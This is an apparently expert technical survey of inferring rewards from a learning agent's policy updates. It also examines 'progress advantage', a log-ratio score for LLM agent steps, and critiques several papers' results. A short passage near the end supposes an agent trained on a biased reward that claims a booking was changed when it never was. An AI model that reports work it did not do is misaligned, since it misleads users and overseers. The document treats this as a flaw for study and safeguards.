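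The smallest case has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0. The temperature is 1 and the first policy is uniform. Both actions lead back to the same state, so their Q-values also differ by 1. The second policy therefore gives the better action a probability of $e/(e+1) = 0.731$ and the other 0.269. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.313 and −1.313, which differ by 1, the true difference in reward. The divergence between the two policies is 0.120, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the full formula gives rewards of −0.205 and −1.205. Both are 1.205 below the true values, and this constant shift does not change the best policy.

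If the true reward depends only on the state, the observer can also search for a state-only reward and a shaping term that together reproduce $\bar r$. In a deterministic environment, this recovers the true reward up to a constant. Removing the shaping also makes the reward safer to reuse, because shaping that was harmless under the original dynamics may be harmful under new ones.

Jacq and colleagues checked the theorem in a small grid world with a discount factor of 0.96 and a temperature of 0.3. The learner's first policy was uniform and scored −19.7. One soft policy improvement raised its score to 0.72. From these two policies alone, the observer recovered a reward, trained on it and scored 5.68, the best possible. The state-only reward did equally well.

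The observer outperforms the learner by so much because it can plan with the reward until its policy stops improving, whereas the learner has made only one update. Unlike Bob, the observer also knows the dynamics and the probability of every action in every state, including states the learner might never visit.

### Working from trajectories alone

In practice the observer sees a batch of trajectories from each policy, which it has to use in place of the policies themselves. Jacq and colleagues proceed as follows:

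1. Fit a policy to each batch by making the observed actions as likely as possible, with a term intended to keep the fitted policy from becoming too deterministic.
2. For each update, train a function of the state to predict the logarithm of the ratio between the old and new fitted probabilities. Its average over the old policy's actions is the divergence in the formula.
3. Set the initial reward to the logarithm of a policy fitted to the last batch.
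4. Adjust the reward so that it agrees with all the updates at once.

The last step is necessary because the formula gives a different reward for each update, each with its own unknown shaping. If the learner pursued the same goal throughout, one common reward plus a separate shaping term for each update should reproduce all of these rewards. The algorithm trains the common reward and the shaping terms together to minimise the squared differences between their sums and the rewards from the formula.

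The third step is imitation, which gives the search its starting point. If the learner had finished learning, its last two policies would be the same, the divergence would be zero, and the formula would reduce to the logarithm of the final policy. Without this starting point, the fit in larger environments converged to rewards that didn't generalise to new states. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes a method that relies on this special case. It treats a cloned policy as optimal, inverts the soft update against a uniform starting policy, and uses the resulting log-ratio as the reward for further training. That ties the reward to the demonstrator's level, whereas Jacq and colleagues use imitation only to start the search. They do not report how much of their final result comes from the starting point.

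The trajectory version was tested in the same grid world with four kinds of learner. These included soft value iteration, which updates its value estimates directly, without first evaluating a fixed policy; Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience; and "random improvements", which are mixtures of the uniform policy and the optimal one. After each update, the observer received 1,000 state-action pairs. The scores are averages over ten runs.

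| Learner | Learner's best score | Observer's score | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.18 | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 10 |

Even when the learner followed the assumed rule, estimating the policies from samples lowered the observer's score from 5.68 to 4.68. When the learner used Q-learning, the observer's average was lower than the learner's. Jacq and colleagues conclude that the observer outperforms or equals the learner in every case. That is defensible given the spreads, but the Q-learning result gives no sign of an advantage.

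They also say the method is fairly insensitive to the learner's algorithm. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Their Q-learning agent and soft value iteration both choose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, the same form as a soft policy improvement. The random improvements do not come from a learning rule, but each one mixes in some of the optimal policy, so the most likely action in each state is already the best one.

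The observer also assumed a temperature of 0.7 when the true one was 0.3, but this only rescales the reward because the temperature multiplies the whole formula. An observer that trains with the same wrong temperature still arrives at the same policy.

### Simulated robots

PPO, the algorithm that Brown and colleagues' robots used, is a more demanding test because it limits how far each update can move from the old policy. Jacq and colleagues trained PPO learners on four simulated robot tasks. Each learner collected 32 runs in parallel before each update, and the observer saw only one, with 2,048 state-action pairs. The observer then cloned the learner's last observed behaviour and trained the cloned policy with PPO on the recovered reward for 2 million steps.

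In the table, 0 is the score of the first policy the observer saw and 1 is the score of the last. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target.

| Task | Learner's updates shown | Observer's final score |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 10 to 20 | 1.54 ± 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah | 30 to 40 | 1.40 ± 0.25 |
| Ant | 10 to 30, every fifth | 1.53 ± 0.60 |
| Hopper | 10 to 30, every fifth | −0.99 ± 0.78 |

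On Reacher and HalfCheetah, the observer clearly outperformed the learner's last policy. On Ant it did so on average, but by less than one standard deviation. On Hopper, the observer started with a copy of the learner's latest behaviour, but training on the recovered reward left it performing far worse than the learner's earliest observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the robot's frequent early falls made lying on the ground look rewarding, but they did not test this.

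A score of 1.5 means that the observer improved 1.5 times as much as the learner it watched. Because that learner had stopped early, the score does not mean that the observer mastered the task. The paper compares these scores with those of two standard imitation methods, which range from 0.80 to 1.15, but for those methods a score of 1 represents the performance of a near-optimal expert, so the comparison is not very informative.

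### When the learner changes slowly

An observer can infer the wrong reward when the learner does not make soft policy improvements. Suppose again that two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, but the learner starts with a bad habit and picks the better action only 10% of the time. A soft policy improvement at temperature 1 would raise this to 73% in one update, while a learner that takes small steps might get only to 10.8%. An observer who expects soft improvements would take the difference between the logarithms of 10.8% and 89.2% and conclude that the better action is worth 2.1 *less* than the other, mistaking what remains of the habit for a preference.

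Watching more updates doesn't help until the learner picks the better action more than half the time. The separate shaping terms can't correct for the error either, since they depend only on states and the error depends on actions.

PPO also takes small steps, which could have caused the same failure on all four robots. Jacq and colleagues probably helped avoid this by skipping the first ten or more updates. By then, the actions that the learners took often may have been mostly good.

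### Assuming that the learner follows the gradient

The slow learner in this example used *gradient ascent*. A policy's expected return depends on its parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises this return fastest. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) assume that the learner always moves in this direction. They call their algorithm LOGEL.

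LOGEL needs the reward to be a weighted sum of features that the observer can measure, such as a robot's forward speed and the effort of its motors. Let $\omega$ be the list of weights and $\psi(\theta)$ the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy with parameters $\theta$. The expected return is the weighted sum of these totals, so one gradient step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t \nabla\psi(\theta_t)\, \omega$$

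where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each column of the matrix $\nabla\psi$ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to get more of one feature. The observed change is a mixture of these directions, and the proportions of the mixture are the reward weights.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and a learning rate of 1. Moving them in the direction (1, 0) increases speed, and (0.5, 1) saves effort. If the learner's parameters change by (2.5, 1), this is twice the first direction plus once the second, so speed has a weight of 2 and saving effort a weight of 1. With many updates and noisy estimates, no weights fit perfectly, and LOGEL takes those with the smallest total squared error:

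$$\hat\omega = \Big(\sum_t \eta_t^2\, \nabla\psi_t^{\top} \nabla\psi_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla\psi_t^{\top} (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

The observer can estimate $\nabla\psi$ from trajectories without seeing any rewards, because it can measure the features. If it does not know the learner's parameters, it first clones a policy from each batch of trajectories. If it does not know the learning rates either, it alternates between solving for the weights and solving for the rates. Doubling all the weights and halving all the rates gives the same fit, so the observer can then determine the weights only relative to one another, which is enough to find the best policy.

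LOGEL does not require the learner to improve at every update. If a gradient step is too long and lowers the return, a ranking by date will contain a wrong label, but the direction of the step still gives LOGEL information about the reward.

Ramponi and colleagues prove two bounds on the error in the weights. When the observer knows the policy parameters, the error is at most proportional to

$$\frac{M}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{dq \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln dq}{m}} + \sqrt{dq}\right)$$

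with high probability. Here $n$ is the number of trajectories per policy, $m$ the number of updates, $d$ the number of policy parameters and $q$ the number of features. $M$ limits the size of the gradients, $\delta$ is part of the allowed chance of failure, and $\lambda$ is larger when the updates distinguish the features more clearly. With 20 parameters and 5 features, going from one update to ten reduces the bracket by only 12%, from 12.1 to 10.7, if one ignores the unstated constants. Ten times as many trajectories would cut the whole bound by 68%.

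The other bound applies when the observer sees only trajectories from before and after a single update, and the policies add normally distributed noise to a linear rule. The error again shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. Both theorems assume that the learner follows the gradient and that the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

### Experiments with the gradient method

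Ramponi and colleagues first tested LOGEL on a learner that followed the gradient in a grid world of five regions, each with its own reward. Given the true policy parameters and enough trajectories, LOGEL recovered the reward weights from a single update. With only five short trajectories per policy, it still recovered them after several updates. More updates thus helped more than one would expect from the bound.

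They then withheld the parameters and tried four learners: their gradient learner, Q-learning, soft policy improvement and soft value iteration. LOGEL recovered good weights from all four. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient learner, as expected from the bad-habit example, and needed more updates than LOGEL for Q-learning and soft value iteration.

On the robot tasks, the learner was again PPO, which does not follow the plain gradient. The observers received updates 10 to 20 on Reacher and Hopper. LOGEL found an effective reward on both, though policies trained on its Reacher reward learned more slowly. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on Hopper again.

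LOGEL had a considerable advantage on Hopper because it was given two features, the distance moved since the previous step and the size of the action. Hopper's standard reward consists mostly of forward speed, a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for large actions. LOGEL therefore had to learn only two weights, while its competitors had to learn a neural network. The result shows that LOGEL works well when someone already knows roughly what the reward is made of.

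T-REX was among those competitors, with its trajectories ranked by date, so Brown and colleagues' experiment is not the only test of date order in control tasks. T-REX recovered a good reward on Hopper but failed on Reacher. In another version of the paper, Ramponi and colleagues add that LOGEL did better than T-REX on Hopper, but they call the comparison unfair because T-REX was not designed for this setting.

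Another LOGEL experiment used a simulated car that had to enter a busier road at a crossing. The car followed rules with adjustable thresholds. This rule-based policy had no gradient, and a different kind of algorithm tuned the thresholds. The observer approximated the rules with a linear policy and watched ten updates.

| Feature | True weight | Recovered weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.0017 | 0.0401 |
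| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.0003 | 0.0174 |
| Slowing down sharply | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Crash or safety violation | 0.9980 | 0.9424 |

Crashes matter most in both the true and the recovered reward, but the weight on a crash is nearly 600 times the weight on time in the true reward and only about 24 times in the recovered one. A car trained on the recovered weights would therefore accept far more risk to save time. The team describes the two sets of weights as quite similar, but calls the experiment preliminary and warns that errors in a reward for driving can cause dangerous situations.

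LOGEL can go wrong in the opposite way to Jacq and colleagues' method. Suppose a learner that makes soft policy improvements already picks the better of two actions 90% of the time. At temperature 1, its next update lowers this to 73%, because the entropy bonus for varying its actions outweighs the lost reward. LOGEL treats this drop as evidence that the better action is bad. This probably matters little for learners that start out nearly random, since their first updates make the better actions more likely under either rule.

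Many neural network optimisers, including the popular Adam, cause a subtler error by rescaling steps so that every parameter moves by a similar amount. Suppose two separate choices are each controlled by one parameter, and the first choice is worth ten times as much as the second. A plain gradient step moves the first parameter ten times as far. Adam's first step moves both equally, so LOGEL would estimate that the two choices are worth the same.

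An observer who can see the learner's gradients does not need features, though few observers can see another system's gradients. *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2020) studies an observer who sees noisy gradient estimates at parameter settings the learner chose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) treats several learners that start from random points. The observer runs its own search, which follows the observed gradients with added noise. In the long run, this search visits each parameter setting in proportion to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is the expected reward there. If it visits one setting about 2.7 times as often as another, the first has an expected reward higher by 1.

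### Replacing the features with a neural network

Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, keep the gradient assumption but replace the weighted features with a neural network that can represent any reward. Their observer sees only states and actions. Ramponi and colleagues assumed known policy parameters only in their first grid-world experiment, not throughout their experiments as Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues write.

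Their learner produces only one trajectory between policy changes, which is too little data to clone a policy from. They therefore group consecutive trajectories into *bundles* and clone one policy from each, as if the policy had stayed the same within a bundle. The reward network then learns to assign each state a reward that, when multiplied by the policy's gradient for the action leading to that state, accounts for the change in policy parameters from one bundle to the next.

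Comparing the parameters of two cloned networks is risky, because networks with quite different weights can behave identically. The team reduces this problem by starting each clone from the previous one and using only the last layer of weights when fitting the reward.

The method assumes that the learner uses REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm, with a known and small learning rate, and that the observer sees every state and action. The rate has to be small so that the policies in a bundle are nearly the same. Sivakumar and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of the cloned policy that shows the trade-off:

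$$\frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(B-1)\,\epsilon + \frac{4}{BT}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta} + 2\big((B-1)\,\epsilon\big)^2$$

$B$ is the number of trajectories in a bundle, $T$ is their length, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\epsilon$ is the largest possible change in any action's probability between consecutive trajectories. Larger bundles shrink the middle term by providing more data, but they increase the other two by mixing policies that differ more.

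The bound is uninformative in the team's own experiment, which used bundles of 15 and a discount factor of 0.999. With those values, the first term is about 56,000 times $\epsilon$. The squared error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.000018. At that rate, no action's probability could shift by more than 9 percentage points over all 5,000 trajectories, so the learner would have learned almost nothing.

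The experiment went well. The learner had to cross a 7-by-7 grid to a goal worth 20 points, with penalties of 2 to 5 points on the other squares. The learner's network had two layers and 16 hidden nodes, and the observer tried several other sizes for its clones. The table compares policies trained on the recovered rewards with the learner's own.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Learner, trained on the true reward | 57.5 ± 4.2 |
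| Observer, same network as the learner | 57.8 ± 0.9 |
| Observer, 8 hidden nodes | 57.9 ± 1.2 |
| Observer, 24 hidden nodes | 57.9 ± 1.3 |
| Observer, 32 hidden nodes | 46.9 ± 3.9 |
| Observer, 3 layers | 52.2 ± 3.0 |
| Observer, 5 layers | 54.9 ± 1.3 |

With most two-layer networks, the observer matched the learner's reward, but with 32 hidden nodes it earned almost a fifth less. The reward recovered from only the first 750 trajectories had roughly the right shape. When the team trained the reward network ten times, its estimates varied least in the squares the learner had visited often and most in a corner it rarely visited.

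Sivakumar and colleagues tested only one update rule, an unusual version of REINFORCE that multiplies the gradient for each action by the reward of the next state. The textbook version multiplies it by the sum of all later rewards. With the textbook version, the reward network would presumably learn something close to that sum. It would then give a rating of about 18 to a square that leads straight to the goal, even if the learner loses 2 points by entering it.

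### Recovering what the learner believes

All of these methods infer the true reward, but a learner acts on its current estimate of that reward. If Alice loses twice with a good opening through bad luck, she may abandon it, and Bob will conclude that the opening is worse than it is.

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, make the learner's estimates the target. They study *bandits*, which are problems with a single state and several options of unknown average reward, like a row of slot machines. Their learner keeps an estimate $\mu_a$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_a$ for each option, and chooses option $a$ with probability

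$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right)$$

where $v$ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This approximates *Thompson sampling*, a standard algorithm that picks each option as often as it believes that option to be the best.

The observer inverts the rule by computing $\sigma_a v^{-1}(q_a)$ for two options and subtracting one result from the other. This cancels $\kappa$ and leaves the difference between the two estimates. The observer can calculate the uncertainties without seeing any rewards, since they depend only on the learner's initial uncertainty, how often it has tried each option and how noisy the rewards are.

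Suppose $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the learner chooses between two options with probabilities of 84% and 16%. $v$ takes these values at 1 and −1. If both uncertainties are 0.5, the learner believes that the first option is better by 1.0. If further trials have reduced both uncertainties to 0.2, the same probabilities imply a difference of 0.4. A formula with a fixed temperature would give the same difference in both cases.

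Petriconi and colleagues also bound the error in the recovered differences when the learner's rule differs slightly from the assumed one, which none of the other three teams did. The bound applies to learners whose estimates and choices stay close to those of the reference rule. It depends on how accurately the observer knows the choice probabilities and how far the learner's rule departs from the assumed one. The bound loosens as the departure grows, and it does not extend beyond bandits.

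Accurate probabilities matter more as learning goes on. This is also true in Jacq and colleagues' formula, which uses their logarithms. At temperature 1, mistaking a probability of 0.5 for 0.495 changes the inferred reward by 0.01, but mistaking 0.01 for 0.005 changes it by 0.69. Once a learner has nearly settled on one option, small errors in the probabilities of the others dominate the result. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner tries something other than its most frequent choice and both options still have at least a minimum probability. A learner that settles quickly leaves few such rounds, and the observer cannot get more.

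## Scoring an agent's steps by how training changed their probability

Unlike Bob, who has only Alice's games, a developer with two saved versions of a language model can compute the exact probability of every word under both. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to score each step of an agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and exchanging messages with a user. The score, called *progress advantage*, is high if training made the step more likely.

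### Why scores for single steps are expensive

Suppose an agent takes 30 steps to handle a customer's request, and the customer ends up on the wrong flight. The outcome shows that something went wrong, but not at which step. A *process reward model* scores each step. Developers usually train one on labels from people or from repeated simulation. People have to read all 30 steps and judge each in context. Simulation restarts the agent several times after each step, lets it finish, and counts how often it succeeds. With eight continuations per step, labelling one trajectory takes 240 further runs.

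Restarting from an earlier step is practical for mathematics problems, where it takes only computing time. But an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't return to the moment before. Trained scorers also often do poorly on tasks unlike those in their training data. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of single steps in only two tasks, because reliable scores are hard to obtain elsewhere.

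### Why the log-ratio is an advantage

The state $s$ is all the text so far, including tool outputs and the user's messages. The action $a$ is the next *token*, a word or part of a word, so one step of the agent consists of many actions. Training maximises the total reward minus a penalty of $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each token, where $\pi$ is the policy being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy.

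Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total of rewards and later penalties if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts optimally. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total from state $s$ under the optimal policy, including the penalty on the next token. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the update that Jacq and colleagues inverted, except that the reference policy now multiplies the exponential. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $Q^*(s,a) - \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z(s)$. The left side, averaged over the optimal policy's actions, is $V^*(s)$ by definition. The right side is the same for every action, so $V^*(s) = \beta \ln Z(s)$, and therefore

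$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

$A^*$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the average at that state.

Suppose a single state has two actions that end the task with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy gives the better action a probability of 0.731 and the other 0.269. The log-ratios are $\ln(0.731/0.5) = 0.38$ and $\ln(0.269/0.5) = -0.62$. These match the advantages computed directly. The state's value is $V^* = \ln(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62$, and subtracting it from the two rewards gives 0.38 and −0.62.

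The "average" here is the optimal policy's average reward minus the penalty, or 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62. Ordinary advantages, which leave out the penalty, would be 0.27 and −0.73. The gap between the two actions is 1 either way, so subtracting the penalty matters only when comparing actions in different states.

For a single response with no outside events, the tokens' log-ratios add up to DPO's implied reward. This no longer holds when a tool or user can respond unpredictably, so Oh and colleagues aim to estimate the advantage instead. The advantage leaves out luck in how the tool or user responds. Suppose an agent queries a server that answers only half the time, and the task succeeds only if it answers. The query has the same advantage whether or not the server answers, because the agent made the same choice. This is desirable for judging decisions, but it means that even perfect scores could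 not fully predict which attempts succeed.

### From optimal policies to released models

No released model is the optimal policy of the penalised problem, and the difference can distort the scores in several ways.

Training may have stopped early, or it may have penalized distance from a reference policy that kept changing. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes a common version that penalizes distance from the previous policy. One exact update then multiplies each action's old probability by $e^{A/\beta}$ and rescales. In the two-action example, three such updates raise the better action's probability to 95% and change the log-ratios to 0.64 and −2.36. The actions are still in the right order, but the gap between their log-ratios is 3 instead of 1. Real training mostly changes the policy in situations that come up, so a common mistake could score much worse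 than a rare one that does equal harm.

Many training runs replace the explicit penalty with *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set share, often 20%, in one update. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* states that clipping limits the change from one policy to the next. It doesn't limit the total distance from the reference, so ten updates of 20% each can make an action about six times as likely. Oh and colleagues argue that clipping has the same effect as a penalty, but their proof that the policy stays close to the reference assumes it is within the clipping range of the reference. Even then, the derivation needs the exponential form of the optimal policy, which many policies close to the reference lack.

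The most serious gap is probably the choice of reference model. The proof requires the model from just before reinforcement learning, but companies rarely release that version, so four of the paper's five pairs compare the final model with its *base model*, which has learned only to continue text. The fifth pair, Olmo 3, uses a checkpoint from after DPO. For the other four, the log-ratio also includes the effects of training before reinforcement learning, such as learning to follow a chat format. If the base model writes a well-formed tool call 1% of the time and the final model does so 90% of the time, the call gets a log-ratio of 4.5, whether or not it is the right call.

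Oh and colleagues present the high scores of tool calls as a strength. In their example, an airline agent correctly refuses to cancel a booking. Its tool calls have low probabilities under the final model but positive log-ratios. Those calls are all correct, though, so the example has no wrong call to compare them with.

They recommend a reference that is neither too far from the final model nor too close to it. To test this, they mixed the weights of Qwen3.5-9B and its base model in different proportions and used the mixtures as references. Simple averaging mostly made the scores worse at predicting success. A merging method that handles conflicts between the two sets of weights made the scores better at predicting success over a wide range of proportions. This supports the recommendation, but the test covers only one model and one set of 50 tasks.

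### Choosing among eight attempts

In the main experiment, an agent attempted each task eight times, and the score was used to pick one attempt. The tasks came from four benchmarks: BFCL (sequences of tool calls), WebShop (finding a product in a simulated shop), AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) and the airline part of τ²-bench (customer service with a simulated customer). The table gives success rates in per cent. "Best trained scorer" is the highest success rate among three existing reward models, and "perfect choice" counts a task as solved if any of the eight attempts succeeded.

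| Benchmark and agent | Average attempt | One attempt without randomness | Best trained scorer | Progress advantage | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Gemma 4 4B | 17.5 | 19.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 |
| BFCL, Qwen3.5 9B | 38.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 4B | 41.6 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen3.5 9B | 26.4 | 21.0 | 33.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| AgentDojo, Gemma 4 4B | 38.8 | 48.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
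| AgentDojo, Qwen3.5 9B | 89.0 | 94.8 | 88.7 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| Airline, Gemma 4 4B | 34.5 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Airline, Qwen3.5 9B | 64.8 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |

Averaged over the benchmarks, progress advantage reached 38.8% with Gemma and 62.1% with Qwen, compared with 33.6% and 55.8% for the best other scoring method. The paper reports these differences as relative gains of 15.5% and 11.3%, which equal 5.2 and 6.3 percentage points.

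With Gemma, nearly all of the lead comes from the airline tasks. With Qwen, the next-best method did equally well on those tasks, so the lead comes from the other three benchmarks. Picking from eight attempts did no better on BFCL, and worse on AgentDojo, than making one attempt with the randomness switched off, which takes about an eighth of the compute. The trained scorers were also not very strong baselines, since two were trained on mathematical reasoning and the third on conversations between users and chatbots.

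Oh and colleagues therefore built a scorer specifically for WebShop, following a published method called AgentPRM. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, the steps AgentPRM chose led to success on 33 of 100 tasks. Progress advantage reached 35, as did a scorer twice the agent's size. When the team trained the agent further on WebShop by reinforcement learning and used the version from before that training as the reference, progress advantage's result rose to 38. This pair of models fits the theory best, because the reference is the true starting point and the training included a penalty.

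A larger problem is that the team used the outcomes to choose how to turn token scores into one number per attempt. It tried 25 rules, such as averaging the tokens in each step and taking the lowest average, and reported the best rule for each benchmark and model. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so one task is worth 2 points, and the best of 25 uninformative rules could beat the average attempt by several points through luck. Gemma's gain of 13.5 points on these tasks looks too large for luck alone, but luck could explain the gain of 3.4 on WebShop.

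The paper acknowledges that these results are optimistic and repeats the comparison with one fixed rule. Progress advantage still had the best average rank of the eight methods, at 2.44 compared with 3.38 for the next best. But the team chose the fixed rule by its ranks on the same tasks, and the rule given in the paper's text differs from the one in the table's caption. The paper reports only ranks for this test, so how much the fixed rule lowers the success rate is unknown.

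### Predicting success and locating the fatal step

The second experiment used the scores to predict whether a finished attempt had succeeded. The measure, *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares progress advantage with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read each conversation and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

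| Agent | Airline, progress advantage | Airline, Claude | Retail, progress advantage | Retail, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.690 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.678 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.650 | 0.864 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.664 | 0.656 |

The paper's introduction describes progress advantage as substantially better than all the alternatives here, including Claude. That is wrong for the 114 retail tasks, where Claude was far ahead for three of the four agents. The results on the 50 airline tasks are very uncertain. Qwen3 14B solved only six of them, and the 95% interval for its score runs from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues do not claim statistical significance in general.

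These figures also use the best of the 25 rules. The team chose from the same rules when scoring steps with each model's probabilities alone. Averaged over both domains and all four agents, the final model's probabilities reached 0.679, the reference model's 0.695 and the log-ratio 0.732, so comparing the two models evidently helps. But published methods that use only the final model's confidence, without a choice among 25 rules, averaged between 0.51 and 0.56, so much of the log-ratio's lead over them may come from choosing the rule afterwards.

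On the airline tasks, successful and failed attempts already had different scores at the first step. An advantage should measure only the quality of a choice, with the difficulty of the situation subtracted. The early difference could mean that the agent's first step decides the outcome, but it seems more likely that the score partly reflects which kinds of request the agent handles well. That helps predict success but doesn't measure progress. On the retail tasks, the scores of the two groups differed only near the end.

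A trained model and its base model can also score another model's attempts. Scores from Gemma and its base model predicted the success of Qwen3.5 9B's airline attempts with an AUROC of 0.754, slightly better than scores from Qwen and its base model did. This would let a developer monitor an agent whose base model is unavailable.

Only the third experiment directly tested the scores of single steps. Annotators had marked the decisive mistake in each of 184 failed attempts by teams of agents, and the experiment tested whether the step with the lowest score was that mistake. This was difficult for all methods. Progress advantage did nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained for this purpose, on the hand-designed agent teams but not on the rest of the data.

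### Whether training improves single steps

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments yet. Zhu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning improves an agent's individual steps, which progress advantage depends on, but they did not test progress advantage itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on several tasks, put the trained and untrained versions in identical situations, and sampled 16 actions from each. In the grid puzzle, they could calculate the exact value of every action. In the programming task, they counted the unit tests the code passed.

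The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of situations in the puzzle and 46.8% in programming, although it completed more tasks. Its strength was recovering from mistakes, as its actions were better in 65.7% of puzzle situations and 67.3% of programming situations after the team inserted a mistake. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

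This is a problem for progress advantage because the log-ratio is positive on average over the trained model's own choices and negative on average over the reference model's (0.11 and −0.12 in the two-action example). This is true whenever the two models differ, even if training made the model worse. In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the score would therefore tend to be higher for the trained model's steps in many situations where they were no better. It might be more reliable just after a mistake.

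The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the two teams may be measuring different things. The value calculation for the puzzle scores slower routes lower, while a reward for finishing within the limit is the same for fast and slow routes. In programming, a step that gathers information could pass few tests and still help later. The log-ratio might therefore be a fair summary of what training rewarded.

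Zhu and colleagues also summed log-ratios over whole attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Successful attempts by the trained model totaled about 228, compared with 26 for the untrained one. Since all these attempts succeeded, most of the gap probably reflects the trained model's way of working, and perhaps longer attempts. This isn't a problem when all the candidates come from one model, as in Oh and colleagues' tests, but it would distort a comparison between models.

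### How the score differs from a human judgment

Progress advantage needs no new labels, though the reward used in training may have come from human comparisons. Its scores reflect only what that training favoured. If the training reward came from a model that gave high scores to confident closing messages, the sentence "Your booking has been changed" would become more likely. It would then get a positive score even in an attempt where the agent never changed the booking. A person comparing two attempts could check the booking and prefer the honest one. Oh and colleagues warn that biases in the training data may carry over into the scores, and they recommend separate safeguards.

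Other automatic scores avoid this by using outside information about the task. *TRACE* (2026) measures how easily a frozen copy of the starting model can predict the known correct answer from the transcript so far. If a search result raises the answer's average log-probability per token from −2 to −1, the value of the state rises by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. *ProCredit* (2026) rewards each turn in proportion to the change in measured progress on the task, so a turn that undoes earlier work gets a negative score. Scores from both methods can go against the model's habits, but they require a known answer or a set of checks, which a deployed agent usually lacks.

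Developers can also train on the log-ratio. In its main experiments, *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* uses the log-ratio between a DPO-trained model and its reference as each token's advantage. If the earlier training rewarded confident messages about bookings that never changed, the new training would reward them again.

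## What watching a learner can and cannot reveal

The methods that infer a reward from policy updates each assume a particular update rule, but Bob does not know which rule Alice follows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what he could still be sure of learning under weaker assumptions, which describe how well Alice eventually performs but not how she updates her policy.

The simplest version has only one state. The learner chooses from the same list of actions $T$ times and sees the reward of each choice. The observer sees only the choices and estimates the reward function anew at every step. Asking for a single estimate at the end would change little, since the observer could usually average its running estimates.

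### Two descriptions of a learner

*Regret* is the reward the learner would have earned by always taking the best action, minus what it actually earned:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t)\big)$$

Here $R^*$ is the true reward function, $a^*$ is the best action, and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so its average regret per step approaches zero. For example, if regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$, it is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

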